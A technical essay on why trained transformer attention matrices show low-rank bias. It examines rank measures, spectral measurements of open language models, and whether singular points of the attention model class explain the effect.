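# Low-rank bias in attention layers and whether singular points of the model class explain it

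## Attention, rank and implicit bias

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, use attention layers to update the representation of each token (a word or piece of a word) with information from other tokens. Each layer consists of several attention heads, and each head contains a matrix that determines how strongly any two tokens interact. In trained networks this matrix often appears to have a lower rank than the architecture allows, which means, roughly, that the head responds to fewer features of the tokens than it could. The usual training objectives contain no explicit term for rank, so the pattern needs an explanation.

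*Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) proposed a geometric explanation for low-rank bias. The functions an attention layer can compute form a curved set that is not smooth at some points. If low-rank layers sit at those points and training tends to end there, the shape of the set would explain the low rank. *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?* (Ribot, Alexandr and Seigal, 2026) has since disputed this explanation.

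### One attention head

A head receives t tokens, each a vector of d numbers. Place them side by side as the columns x₁, …, x_t of a d × t matrix X. The head has three weight matrices: the query weights Q and the key weights K, each with a rows and d columns, and the value weights V, with d′ rows and d columns. The number a is the head dimension. To set how much token i draws on token j, the head computes a query Qx_i and a key Kx_j, both vectors of length a, and takes their dot product:

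(Kx_j)ᵀ(Qx_i) = x_jᵀKᵀQx_i = x_jᵀAx_i, where A = KᵀQ.

K and Q affect the output only through the d × d attention matrix A. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write the whole attention pattern using this product, without separate keys or queries, but warn that computing it that way would be very inefficient. The two thin factors save computation. They are not unique. As Henry and colleagues note, replacing K by CK and Q by (Cᵀ)⁻¹Q, for any invertible a × a matrix C, leaves A unchanged.

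The original design, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, divides the scores by √a and passes them through a softmax. The softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them so that, for each token i, the weights over all j add up to one. The output for token i is then the average of the vectors Vx_j under those weights. With the factor 1/√a absorbed into A, softmax attention is the map

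X ↦ VX softmax(XᵀAX),

with the softmax acting on each column. (Real transformers multiply by a further output matrix after V; for a single head the two combine into one.)

Lightning attention, also known as linear attention, leaves the softmax out:

X ↦ VXXᵀAX.

The number of operations in lightning attention grows linearly with the number of tokens, while in softmax attention it grows quadratically. Each output of lightning attention is a cubic polynomial in the entries of X and is linear in each of V, K and Q separately, so the tools of algebraic geometry apply. The exact theorems are therefore mostly about lightning attention, although the original transformer and most of its descendants use softmax.

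As a small example of an attention head, let d = 3 and a = 2, let K have rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let Q have rows (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). Then A has rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so the third coordinate of a token has no effect on any score. Let the tokens be the three standard unit vectors. The scores for token 1 are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax (without the scaling) turns them into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, whereas lightning attention uses the scores themselves as weights. Token 3 scores zero with every token, including itself, so softmax gives it a uniform average and lightning attention gives it an output of zero.

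### Rank and stable rank

The matrix A in the example stretches the direction (1, 1, 0) by a factor of 3, leaves the length of (1, −1, 0) unchanged, and sends (0, 0, 1) to zero. The factors 3, 1 and 0 are its singular values. In general, a matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid (possibly a flattened one), and the singular values are the lengths of its semi-axes. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which is 2 for A.

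Exact rank is a poor measure for trained weights. A matrix with rows (2, 2, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0) has singular values 4, 0 and 0, so its rank is 1. Changing the second 2 in the second row to 2.01 raises the rank to 2, although the second singular value is only about 0.005. Training on noisy data with finite-precision numbers rarely makes a singular value exactly zero, so almost every trained matrix strictly has full rank, and claims about low rank have to refer to approximate rank.

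One such measure is stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The head above has stable rank (9 + 1 + 0)/9 ≈ 1.11, and the matrix with the 2.01 in it has stable rank 1.000002, practically unchanged from 1. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) states that stable rank lies between 1 and the rank and that, unlike rank, it varies continuously with the matrix.

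Stable rank is continuous, but according to *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024), it satisfies none of the fundamental properties of rank. One of these failures matters for attention. The rank of a product never exceeds the rank of either factor, so low rank in K or Q guarantees low rank in A = KᵀQ. Stable rank offers no such guarantee. If K = diag(1, 3) and Q = diag(3, 1), each has stable rank 1.11, but KᵀQ = diag(3, 3) has stable rank 2. The stable rank of the attention matrix therefore can't be inferred from the stable ranks of the key and query weights.

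### The cap and the deficit

Every attention matrix A has rank at most a, because the head computes Ax by first forming Qx, which has only a coordinates, and then applying Kᵀ. In the transformer of Vaswani and colleagues, the token dimension d is 512 and each of the eight heads has a = 64. Elhage and colleagues describe heads of 64 or 128 dimensions as common in models whose token dimension ranges from hundreds to tens of thousands. Almost every attention matrix therefore has low rank in absolute terms before training starts.

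Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, identified this cap as one reason why transformers need such large token dimensions. Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, observe that an ordinary head cannot represent even the dot product xᵀx′ of two tokens, because that requires A to be the identity matrix, which has rank d. They also trained six-layer transformers to infer a hidden linear function from examples in the prompt. Across a range of model sizes, the networks failed unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, proved that a single full-rank head can represent a certain simple target function that low-rank attention cannot even approximate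 unless the number of heads grows exponentially with the token dimension.

None of this requires a theory of training, because the designer chose a. What needs explaining is rank below a, and "rank-deficient" here means only that. If the entries of K and Q are independent Gaussian random numbers, as they roughly are at the start of training, A has rank exactly a with probability one, so a deficit would be a departure from the starting point. The d × d matrices of rank at most r form a set of dimension r(2d − r). For d = 512 and a = 64, the matrices a head can reach form a set of dimension 61,440. Those of rank at most 32 form a set of dimension 31,744, which has zero volume within the larger set.

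The relevant baseline for stable rank is the matrix before training, or a random one of the same shape, rather than the number a. A random Gaussian matrix of size 64 × 512 has rank 64, but its stable rank is only about 35 because its singular values are unequal. A trained key matrix of that size with stable rank 35 would therefore show no deficit.

Low-rank bias is different from a phenomenon with a similar name. Dong and colleagues showed in 2021 that stacks of pure attention layers lose rank doubly exponentially with depth. As *The Gradient Does Not See Rank* (2026) notes, that result is about the rank of the activations, the vectors a network computes from a particular input. It does not determine the rank of the weights.

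### Implicit bias and the model class

Implicit bias is a tendency of training to reach some kinds of solution over others, even though the stated objective does not favor them. Many weight settings often fit the training data equally well, so if training repeatedly ends at the same kind, something other than the loss on the data must be responsible. Ribot and colleagues list low-rank solutions, solutions with few active neurons, and classifiers with the widest possible margin among the documented cases.

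They also list where a preference for simpler solutions could come from: structure in the data, the dynamics of optimisation, the loss function, or the geometry of the set of functions. Structure in the data is an odd inclusion because if the function to be learned has low rank itself, a low-rank solution is correct, and calling it a bias would be misleading. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, is also a borderline case because it is part of the stated objective, but its formula doesn't include rank.

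The geometric explanation concerns a network's model class, which is the set of all functions f_w that the network computes as its weights w vary. The map from w to f_w is the network's parametrisation. Much of the literature calls the model class the neuromanifold, although *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is often far from smooth. For one lightning head, the model class consists of all maps X ↦ VXXᵀAX with rank(A) ≤ a. Lowering the rank bound to a − 1, a − 2 and so on gives a nested sequence of submodels.

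The smallest interesting example has d = 2, a = 2, two tokens and one output number per token (d′ = 1), so K, Q and V together have ten weights. The functions they produce are pairs of cubic polynomials in four variables, which form a 40-dimensional space. Henry and colleagues show that the model class inside this space has only five dimensions. Four of the ten degrees of freedom don't affect the function because the matrix C can change K and Q without changing A. Another has no effect because multiplying A by a nonzero number and dividing V by the same number doesn't change the function. Training takes place in the ten-dimensional space of weights, but the outputs depend only on the corresponding point in the five-dimensional model class.

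### Training as a search for the nearest point

Suppose the training inputs are X₁, …, X_n and the desired outputs are the values h(X₁), …, h(X_n) of some target function h. The squared loss of a function f is

L(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(Xᵢ) − h(Xᵢ)‖².

The right-hand side can be read as the square of a distance between f and h, where two functions are close when their outputs on the training inputs are close on average. Minimising the loss over all weight settings then means finding the point of the model class nearest to h. The target h is an arbitrary point of the surrounding space and usually lies outside the model class. The same holds when the desired outputs are noisy, if we take h to be the best least-squares fit among all functions in the surrounding linear space. By Pythagoras' theorem, the loss of every f in the model class then equals its squared distance to h plus a constant.

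This is a genuine distance only if no two different functions agree on all the training inputs. Ribot and colleagues note that a sufficiently large and general data set ensures this when the function space is finite-dimensional. In the small example above, each output is a cubic with 20 coefficients, so 20 generic inputs are enough.

The translation is exact for squared loss. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct next token. The translation holds only by analogy for that loss, though Marchetti and colleagues cite work that extends parts of the geometry to it. Whatever the loss, gradient descent also changes the weights in small steps using only the local slope, so it can stop at a function that is closest only within its neighbourhood, or stall at one that is not even locally closest. The nearest-point picture therefore describes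 where good fits lie but does not by itself determine which one a training run reaches.

### The argument as four premises

Henry and colleagues make their suggestion in a few sentences that follow a theorem about the non-smooth points of a single lightning layer. Singularities, they write, "often attract the learning dynamics", and their theorem "might suggest" an explanation for low-rank solutions, at least in the single-layer lightning case. Written out in full and extended to attention in general, the argument has four premises:

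1. Trained attention has lower rank than the architecture permits.
2. Rank-deficient layers are singular points of the model class, that is, points where it is not smooth, such as a cusp, a crossing or the tip of a cone.
3. Singular points attract gradient-based training, whatever the data.
4. This attraction, and not something else, produces the low rank.

The first is a matter of measurement and the second of algebra, but the third is harder to pin down because "attract" can mean several things. Marchetti and colleagues explain it through the nearest-point problem. On a smooth stretch of a curve, shifting the target sideways normally shifts the nearest point as well, but at a sharp corner a wedge of targets can share the corner as their nearest point. In this sense, attraction concerns where the best fits lie. The word could also mean that gradient descent slows down or stays near singular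 points once it gets close, which is a claim about trajectories. In Bayesian terms, it could mean that the weights around such points have a large share of the posterior probability. Evidence for attraction in one sense is not necessarily evidence for it in another.

The clause "whatever the data" separates this proposal from the view that low-rank targets lead to low-rank fits. Premise 4 is a causal claim that the other three do not imply. Even if singular points attracted training and rank-deficient layers were singular, weight decay could still be what lowers the rank in practice.

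## Low rank as measured in trained attention layers

The geometric explanation requires trained heads whose attention matrix A = KᵀQ has rank below the head dimension a. Many published measurements are of other matrices, such as a single weight matrix or the matrix of scores a head produces on a particular text. They also use several measures of rank, which can give very different numbers for the same matrix.

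### Four things called low rank

The head dimension a caps the rank of an attention matrix before training starts, so a head that uses all a dimensions has no rank deficit. Premise 1 is about low-rank weights, meaning attention matrices whose rank, exact or approximate, is below that cap after training.

Low-rank fine-tuning makes low-rank changes to a model's weights. The best-known method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes a pretrained weight matrix and trains only a correction to it, written as a product of two thin matrices. The user chooses the rank of the correction, much as the designer of a transformer chooses a. Adding a rank-8 correction to a full-rank 768 × 768 matrix gives a matrix of rank at least 760. Low-rank fine-tuning can therefore succeed even if the weights have full rank both before and after.

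The collapse that Dong and colleagues described affects the tokens, not the weights. Without skip connections or feed-forward layers in between, repeated averaging makes the tokens, which are the columns of X, nearly identical.

### One matrix, several ranks

Take a head with a = 64 whose attention matrix has one singular value of 4 and 63 singular values of 1. The measures in common use give these results:

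| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact rank | 64 |
| Stable rank | 4.9 |
| The same ratio without the squares | 2.2 |
| Components needed for 90% of the variance (the sum of squared singular values) | 57 |
| Components needed for 95% of the sum of singular values | 61 |
| Effective rank (exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values) | 62 |

Stable rank is low here because one direction is strong, while the thresholds and the entropy are high because the other directions are far from negligible. The weak directions matter more for the geometric explanation. The relative distance from A to the nearest matrix of rank r is the square root of the share of variance in the singular values after the r-th. In the example, the relative distance to the nearest matrix of rank 32 is 64%, even though the stable rank is below 5. A low stable rank therefore doesn't show that a layer is close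 to a submodel of low rank.

### The attention matrix in open language models

*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) gives the most direct measurement, the singular values of the query-key product for every head of five pretrained language models. The table below shows Lee's median number of components needed to capture 90% of the variance, and the stable rank, which is one divided by the leading component's share of the variance. Lee reports that share only to the nearest percent, so a stable rank of 25 could be anything from 22 to 29. For comparison, the columns headed "random" give approximate values, rounded to the nearest five, for the product of two independent Gaussian matrices of the same shapes.

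| Model | a | 90% of variance, trained | 90% of variance, random | Stable rank, trained | Stable rank, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 64 | 49 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 55 | 17 | 40 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 105 | 25 | 75 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 105 | 25 | 70 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 110 | 25 | 80 |

Lee calls these spectra flat and concludes that the attention matrix is incompressible. This is a fair warning to engineers who want to shrink the head dimension, because cutting the median Mistral head from rank 128 to rank 66 would still change its matrix by about 32%. But "flat" is a less accurate description of the spectra. A completely flat spectrum would need 58 of 64 components, or 116 of 128, to reach 90% of the variance. GPT-2 is close to random by this measure, but the four newer models need only about 60 to 70% as many components as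 random matrices, and their stable ranks are less than half the random values.

These models therefore have a rank deficit, but it is approximate and moderate. In the three largest models, the last 1% of the variance is spread over 21 to 26 of the 128 components. A small final singular value wouldn't be strong evidence of a deficit. In a random matrix of GPT-2's shape, deleting the smallest singular value changes the matrix by only about 8%, so even an untrained head is fairly close to a matrix of rank a − 1.

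Lee's paper is a single-author preprint with at least one inconsistency. Its abstract counts 5,888 heads, but the counts it lists for the five models add up to 2,928. The four newer models rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on token position, and Lee computed the product without that rotation. If K and Q have full rank, the rotation leaves the rank at a, but it can change the singular values.

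In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) also measured the query-key product, as well as the product of each head's value and output matrices. They found that both lose rank as weight decay rises. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of the sum of all the singular values, unsquared, so their figures are not directly comparable with Lee's.

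### Single weight matrices

Other studies report low rank in the query, key or value matrices separately. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, examined attention and feed-forward weights in six pretrained transformers, from BERT (110 million parameters) to GPT-J (about 6 billion). They found stable ranks "drastically smaller than the dimension of the matrix", which varied with matrix type and layer.

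Two details weaken the connection to premise 1. Their version of stable rank leaves out the squares, so it is the square root of the one used here. By their measure, a random 4096 × 4096 Gaussian matrix, the size of GPT-J's query matrix, has a stable rank of about 32, so a value drastically smaller than 4096 can occur without any training.

A layer's query matrix stacks the query weights of all its heads. GPT-J has 16 heads per layer with a = 256. If all 16 used the same 256 features of the tokens, the stacked matrix would have rank 256 out of a possible 4096, even though every head could have full rank. Low rank in the stacked matrix can therefore come from overlap between heads rather than from low rank within any one head.

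*Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares pretrained language models from one architecture family that differ in size, language, tokenizer and training corpus. Their weight spectra follow similar trends with depth, with effective rank falling in the late layers. The fall is clearest in the attention output matrix and the second feed-forward matrix, whose outputs are added to the token vectors. The query, key and value weights, taken jointly, show a similar but weaker late decrease. The norms of the attention output and second feed-forward matrices rise almost linearly with depth.

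*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats et al., 2024) analysed transformer weights with random matrix theory. According to *SMoA* (2026), a paper about a fine-tuning method, it found that the spectra have long tails, with no sudden drop in the singular values to near zero. A substantial part of each spectrum stays above numerical noise, so *SMoA* describes pretrained weight matrices as numerically close to full rank. This agrees with Lee's counts for the attention matrix, whose spectrum also declines without a clear cutoff that would define its rank.

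### Scores on real text

The results change when the tokens are included. Lee also ran the five models on 256-token passages from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, the King James Bible and Adam Smith, and computed the matrix of scores XᵀAX for each head. Lee then subtracted each token's average score, which doesn't affect the softmax. In GPT-2, it took two components to reach 90% of the variance in the median head. In the other models it took 8 to 11, whether the head dimension was 64 or 128. The leading component held 72% of the variance in GPT-2 and 41 to 46% in the others, so the stable rank of the scores was between about 1.4 and 2.4.

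Li and Yao (2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, likewise found that a small number of directions dominate the scores in pretrained vision and language transformers. They analysed an idealised model of such scores, with a few large singular values well separated from the bulk, and proved that softmax keeps the large ones while the bulk concentrates at zero. In their model, the stable rank of the resulting attention weights stays bounded when every token can attend to every other, but grows logarithmically when tokens can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models.

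Both results measure activations rather than A, but they still matter because distance in the nearest-point picture depends only on outputs on the training inputs. If the tokens rarely point in some direction, how A acts in that direction hardly affects the loss. A head could therefore be close to a low-rank function on real text even if A is far from any low-rank matrix.

Whether trained heads are like this depends on how much the leading directions vary between texts. A head that used the same ten directions for every text would in effect have rank ten, but one that used a different ten for each text would need many more. Lee thinks the directions differ between texts and argues that the unused dimensions let one head serve many contexts. However, Lee reports only the spectra, which are very stable across the five texts, and doesn't measure how much the directions overlap. Measuring this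 overlap would be more informative about premise 1 than either set of spectra alone.

The same issue arises when measuring linear attention, where a causal layer keeps a running matrix that summarises the earlier tokens. *The Gradient Does Not See Rank* describes two 2026 studies of this matrix's rank. Sun and colleagues report that heads split during pretraining into two groups, one whose running matrices stay at low rank and one whose running matrices stay at high rank. Nazari and Rusch use such measurements to prune keys and queries after training. These networks are closer than softmax transformers to the lightning attention of the theorems. But the running matrix depends on the input text, and its rank doesn't determine the rank of A.

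### Rank during training

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dispelling the Curse of Singularities in Neural Network Optimizations*, tracked stable rank throughout training. They use "singularities" to mean weight matrices and token representations of low stable rank, and they don't analyze the singular points of a model class.

Cao and colleagues mainly plot the feed-forward weights of a twelve-layer transformer, with further plots for the query, key and value matrices. The stable rank of the weights drops sharply early in training, then stays low with minor fluctuations. The stable rank of the token representations follows the same pattern, starting from below 20. The leading singular direction of the weights soon aligns with that of the representations, with a cosine between 0.6 and 1. They say the trend holds for all components of the network.

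The reported stable rank of a 768 × 3072 feed-forward matrix in BERT-base is below 50, compared with about 340 for a random Gaussian matrix of that shape. But as in the 64-dimensional example above, the growth of one singular value is enough to lower the stable rank this much, even if none of the others shrink. The stable ranks of K and Q also don't determine that of KᵀQ.

Cao and colleagues also link low stable rank to failed training. With the learning rate at 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the loss jumped from 4 to 7 near step 85,800, just as the stable ranks of weights and representations dropped further. They added a procedure that detects sudden jumps in the gradient and evens out the largest singular values. At a learning rate of 0.0004, all three ordinary BERT-base runs diverged, while three runs with the procedure trained normally and ended at a loss of 2.6, lower than the ordinary runs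 reached at 0.0001. Accuracy on later tasks was similar or slightly higher. The procedure acts on fewer than one step in 400, so these runs are weak evidence about the effect of a permanently higher stable rank, but nothing in them suggests that the network needs its most dominant directions to stay that dominant.

#### The one-layer analysis

To explain the fall, Cao and colleagues analyse a transformer with one attention layer and a linear feed-forward layer, trained with squared loss to predict the next token's vector. They replace softmax by a clipped linear approximation and keep K equal to Q throughout. Let Z be the matrix of expected token representations, with one row per token, and let φ be the cosine between the leading right singular vectors of K and Z. Their approximate gradient with respect to A is a constant P times a positive factor times ZᵀZ. If P is negative, every step of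 gradient descent adds a multiple of ZᵀZ to A. Most of the addition goes into the leading direction of the representations, which is nearly the direction in which K is already strongest. The largest singular value then outgrows the others. Their theorem states that the stable rank of K falls whenever

stable rank of K > 1 + (stable rank of Z − 1)/φ².

With φ = 0.8 and a stable rank of 20 for the representations, the threshold is about 31. By a second theorem, φ rises with each update. A third gives an estimate of the stable rank of the keys, the vectors that K produces from the tokens. This estimate is about 2.9 when K has a stable rank of 50, the token dimension is 768, and the other numbers are unchanged. In a deeper network, such low-rank outputs become the inputs to later layers. Cao and colleagues use this to explain why weights and representations lose rank together.

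The theorem requires P to be negative, but the paper defines P as the expected squared length of a vector, up to a positive factor, which can't be negative. With a positive P, the same formula would make the stable rank of K rise. This doesn't affect the measured curves, but the analysis doesn't establish why they fall.

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) derives the update that the gradient implies for A and shows that it is a weighted sum of rank-one matrices x_i x_jᵀ, one for each pair of interacting tokens. If the tokens all lay in an r-dimensional subspace, every update would have rank at most r. Real tokens don't lie exactly in a small subspace, and a sum over thousands of pairs can have full rank, so this result only makes it plausible that the weights take on some of the shape of the data's spectrum.

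Saponati and colleagues measured symmetry and directionality in trained models. They found directionality in models that predict each token from the preceding ones, where a few columns of the query-key product had disproportionately large norms. The largest singular value of a matrix is at least as large as the norm of its longest column, so a few very long columns keep the stable rank low. This is another way A can have a low stable rank while most of its singular values remain well away from zero.

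#### The smallest singular values

Two further papers give evidence against exact rank loss during training. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked the largest and smallest singular values of attention weights over a training run, and the number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance. That number stayed well above one, and the smallest singular value did not go to zero in any layer or projection.

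*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) presents a theorem that the distribution of singular values in the query, key and value matrices settles after a certain time. This fits the plateau in the curves of Cao and colleagues. However, the theorem is not independent evidence about rank, because it assumes that the matrices have full rank and that the ratio of their largest to smallest singular value stays bounded. The paper justifies the assumption on the grounds that weights are typically at or near full rank during pretraining.

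An early fall in stable rank followed by a plateau also differs from the stepwise growth from near zero that theory predicts when training starts from very small weights.

### Deleting singular values after training

If trained attention weights were effectively low-rank, deleting their small singular values should do no harm. Sharma, Ash and Misra tested this in *The Truth Is in There* (2023) by replacing selected weight matrices of trained language models with low-rank approximations. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, this improved reasoning performance in feed-forward layers but mostly hurt it in attention layers. So the popular lesson of that work, that models can do better at lower rank, doesn't apply to attention.

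*SMoA* reports similar evidence from Staats and colleagues, who found that removing small singular values can raise perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text), especially in models that had gone through alignment training or fine-tuning. Some of what a model learns in these later stages is apparently stored in the directions with small singular values.

Even the scores on real text are less compressible than their spectra suggest. Lee truncated the score matrices to ten components, which keep at least 90% of the variance in the median head, and compared the attention weights before and after. The typical difference per token was 0.31 to 0.46 out of a maximum of 2, which means the truncation moved roughly 15 to 23% of a token's attention to other tokens. For the worst-affected token in a passage, the figure was 45 to 66%. With 40 components, the typical share fell to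 between 2.5 and 7%. Lee didn't measure how truncation affects the model's predictions.

These experiments rule out, at least for the attention layers in the models tested, the idea that the weak directions are just leftover noise around a matrix of truly low rank. None of them shows that training avoids low rank, since a network can rely on its weak directions and still have fewer strong ones than it started with.

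In *The Gradient Does Not See Rank*, Larson trained a version of GPT-2 small to reason in hidden steps, each of which passes the network's state through a 16 × 16 matrix bottleneck. This matrix is an activation, computed afresh for each problem, so the experiment doesn't bear directly on attention weights. In three runs that differed only in their random seed, the exact rank was always 16, but the effective ranks were about 4, 12 and 13. Their accuracies on a test of logical inference were 81.3, 82.8 and 78.9% respectively, so the run with the lowest effective rank was the second most accurate.

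Larson concludes that the loss doesn't favor any particular rank. Cutting the matrix down to rank one also barely changed accuracy, even when the part of the network that reads the matrix received its singular values directly. This second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because a control experiment on an ordinary GPT-2, with no such matrix, gave the same flat result, and so did replacing the relevant vectors with random noise. The spread between seeds is better evidence, but it rests on three runs and 128 test problems. It does show whether repeated runs of the same set-up end at the same rank, which the attention studies rarely check. An attraction strong enough to explain low rank in general should bring those ranks close together.

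### What was held fixed

A rank deficit supports the geometric explanation only if it appears without weight decay and without a low-rank target. Very few of these measurements meet either condition.

Cao and colleagues used weight decay in all their training runs, 0.01 for BERT and 0.1 for GPT-2. In the surveys of pretrained models, the settings were those the models' developers had used, and Kobayashi and colleagues note that the reported weight decay was 0.1 for GPT-3, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and the original vision transformer. Among the studies here, only Kobayashi and colleagues switched off weight decay for attention layers while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed, and the rank was noticeably higher without it. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* omits weight decay only as an assumption in its theorem.

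Full-rank targets are even rarer. Kobayashi and colleagues used one in a small demonstration, where the product of two 5 × 5 matrices had to equal a diagonal matrix with five nonzero entries. For language and images, nobody knows what rank the ideal attention matrix would have. The narrower spectra of LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral could therefore reflect the ideal rank for predicting text, a side effect of weight decay, or a bias of training itself, and the spectra alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

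## Singular points in function space and in parameter space

The second premise of the geometric explanation is that rank-deficient layers are singular points, but two fields define "singular" differently. In algebraic geometry, a singular point is a point where a set, here the model class, is not smooth. In singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of neural networks and similar models, a singularity is a weight setting at which some change of the weights has no first-order effect on the function. Neither property implies the other, so a theorem about one doesn't automatically support a claim about the other.

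### Tangent spaces

A polynomial equation g(x, y) = 0 defines a curve in the plane. The tangent space at a point on the curve consists of the directions in which g does not change to first order. Where the gradient of g is nonzero, the tangent space is the curve's tangent line, which is perpendicular to the gradient. Where the gradient is zero, the tangent space is the whole plane, although the curve has only one dimension. A point of a set is singular if its tangent space has more dimensions than the set.

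Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025) work through two examples in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*. The cusp y² = x³ is singular only at the origin, where the gradient of x³ − y², (3x², −2y), vanishes. The crossing y² = x²(x + 1) is also singular only at the origin, where two branches with slopes 1 and −1 meet and their directions span the plane. The cusp has only one branch, which arrives at the origin along the x-axis and turns back, so no movement along the curve follows its second tangent direction. A cone such as x² + y² = z² is singular in a third way. Its gradient (2x, 2y, −2z) vanishes only at the tip, where the tangent space has three dimensions although the surface has two.

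When several equations define a set, their gradients form the rows of a matrix, the Jacobian. The tangent space is the kernel of the Jacobian, and the singular points are those where the Jacobian has lower rank than at a typical point of the set. This rank test can fail unless the equations generate every polynomial that vanishes on the set. For instance, (x − y)² = 0 describes a straight line, but the gradient of (x − y)² is zero everywhere on it.

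### The closure of a model class

When a network's output is polynomial in its weights and inputs, polynomial equations and inequalities describe its model class. The definition of a singular point uses only the equations, so algebraic geometers usually replace the model class with its closure, the set of all points that satisfy every polynomial equation that holds on the whole model class. The closure can be larger than the model class.

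The model f(x) = w²x, with one weight w, represents the linear functions with nonnegative slope. No nontrivial polynomial equation holds for all of these slopes, so the Zariski closure is the whole line of slopes, and the zero function is a smooth point of it. The zero function is also the nearest point of the model class to every target with negative slope. A boundary point of the model class can therefore be the best fit for many targets without being singular.

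The closure can also contain singular points that the model can't reach. The crossing curve above consists of the points (t² − 1, t(t² − 1)) for real t. Changing both minus signs to plus signs gives the points (t² + 1, t(t² + 1)), which satisfy the equation y² = x²(x − 1). The origin also satisfies this equation and is a singular point of the closure, but no real t gives the origin, because t² + 1 is always at least 1.

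Other points are functions that a network can approach but not compute. A network with two hidden neurons and the activation z³ can compute ((x + εy)³ − x³)/(3ε) for any nonzero ε, which tends to x²y as ε goes to zero. The network cannot compute x²y itself, and the output weights needed to approach it grow like 1/ε.

These complications do not arise for matrices of bounded rank. Every real matrix of rank at most r is a product of two real matrices with inner dimension r, so the set of such products is already closed.

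### Matrices of bounded rank

The 2 × 2 matrices with rows (a, b) and (c, d) form a four-dimensional space. Those of rank at most 1 satisfy ad − bc = 0. The gradient of ad − bc is (d, −c, −b, a), which is zero only at the zero matrix. The matrices of rank at most 1 therefore form a three-dimensional set whose only singular point is the zero matrix. This set is a cone with the zero matrix at its tip, since any multiple of a matrix in the set is also in the set.

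The m × n matrices of rank at most r are those whose minors of size r + 1 are all zero (a minor is the determinant of a square submatrix). The derivative of such a minor with respect to one of its entries is, up to sign, a minor of size r. At a matrix of rank below r, all minors of size r are zero, so the whole Jacobian is zero and the tangent space defined by these equations is the full space of m × n matrices. At a matrix of rank exactly r, the tangent space has dimension r(m + n − r), which is also the dimension of the set. If r is smaller than both m and n, the singular points are therefore exactly the matrices of rank below r.

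Whether a matrix is a singular point depends on the cap on rank, so low rank alone does not make it one. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix of rank 1 is a smooth point of the set of matrices of rank at most 1, which has dimension five. It is a singular point of the set of matrices of rank at most 2, which has dimension eight, because the tangent space there has dimension nine. With a cap of 3, the set is the space of all 3 × 3 matrices, and the matrix is again a smooth point.

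In the original transformer, attention matrices have rank at most 64. The tangent space has dimension 61,440 at a matrix of rank 64, but at a matrix of rank 63 it jumps to 262,144, the dimension of the space of all 512 × 512 matrices. Near a matrix of rank 63, the set of attention matrices looks like the product of a smooth piece of dimension 60,543 and a cone of dimension 897, which consists of the 449 × 449 matrices of rank at most 1. This cone is a larger version of the 2 × 2 cone. This description covers only the matrices A. The function a head computes also depends on its value weights, so the singular points of the set of these functions need a separate theorem.

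Linear networks, which have no activation function, are the model case for the idea that singular points are submodels. A network that computes W₁W₀x with a hidden layer of width h can represent exactly the matrices of rank at most h, as Marchetti and colleagues note, citing Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2020). If h is smaller than the input and output dimensions, the singular points are the matrices of rank below h, and a network with a narrower hidden layer can represent all of them. With more layers, the smallest hidden width takes the place of h.

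### Degenerate parameters

The second sense of singularity concerns the parametrisation. Suppose a network predicts its output with Gaussian noise of variance one, and let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the output f_w(x) with respect to the weights. The Fisher information matrix F is then the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the inputs. For a small change v in the weights, vᵀFv is the average of ‖J(x)v‖², the squared first-order change in the output. (For other kinds of prediction, the gradient of the log-probability replaces J.) A weight setting is a degenerate parameter if F loses rank there, which happens when moving the weights in some direction v changes no output to first order.

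The model f(x) = kqx is the smallest case with a key and a query. If the inputs have mean square one, F has rows (q², kq) and (kq, k²), and its determinant is zero for all k and q, so every weight setting is degenerate. At k = 2 and q = 3, for example, raising k by 2ε and lowering q by 3ε gives the slope (2 + 2ε)(3 − 3ε) = 6 − 6ε², which differs from 6 only to second order. But the functions are the lines through the origin with arbitrary slope, so the model class is a straight line in function space and has no singular point.

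Degeneracy here comes from redundancy, because many pairs (k, q) have the same product. It can also occur without any. Shahverdi and colleagues give the example t ↦ t³, which reaches every point of a line exactly once but has zero derivative at t = 0. Together with the cusp and the crossing, it shows that the two properties can occur separately or together:

| Map from weights | Set it traces | Singular points | Degenerate weight settings |
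|---|---|---|---|
| (k, q) ↦ kq | a line | none | all |
| t ↦ t³ | a line | none | t = 0 |
| t ↦ (t² − 1, t(t² − 1)) | the crossing | the origin | none |
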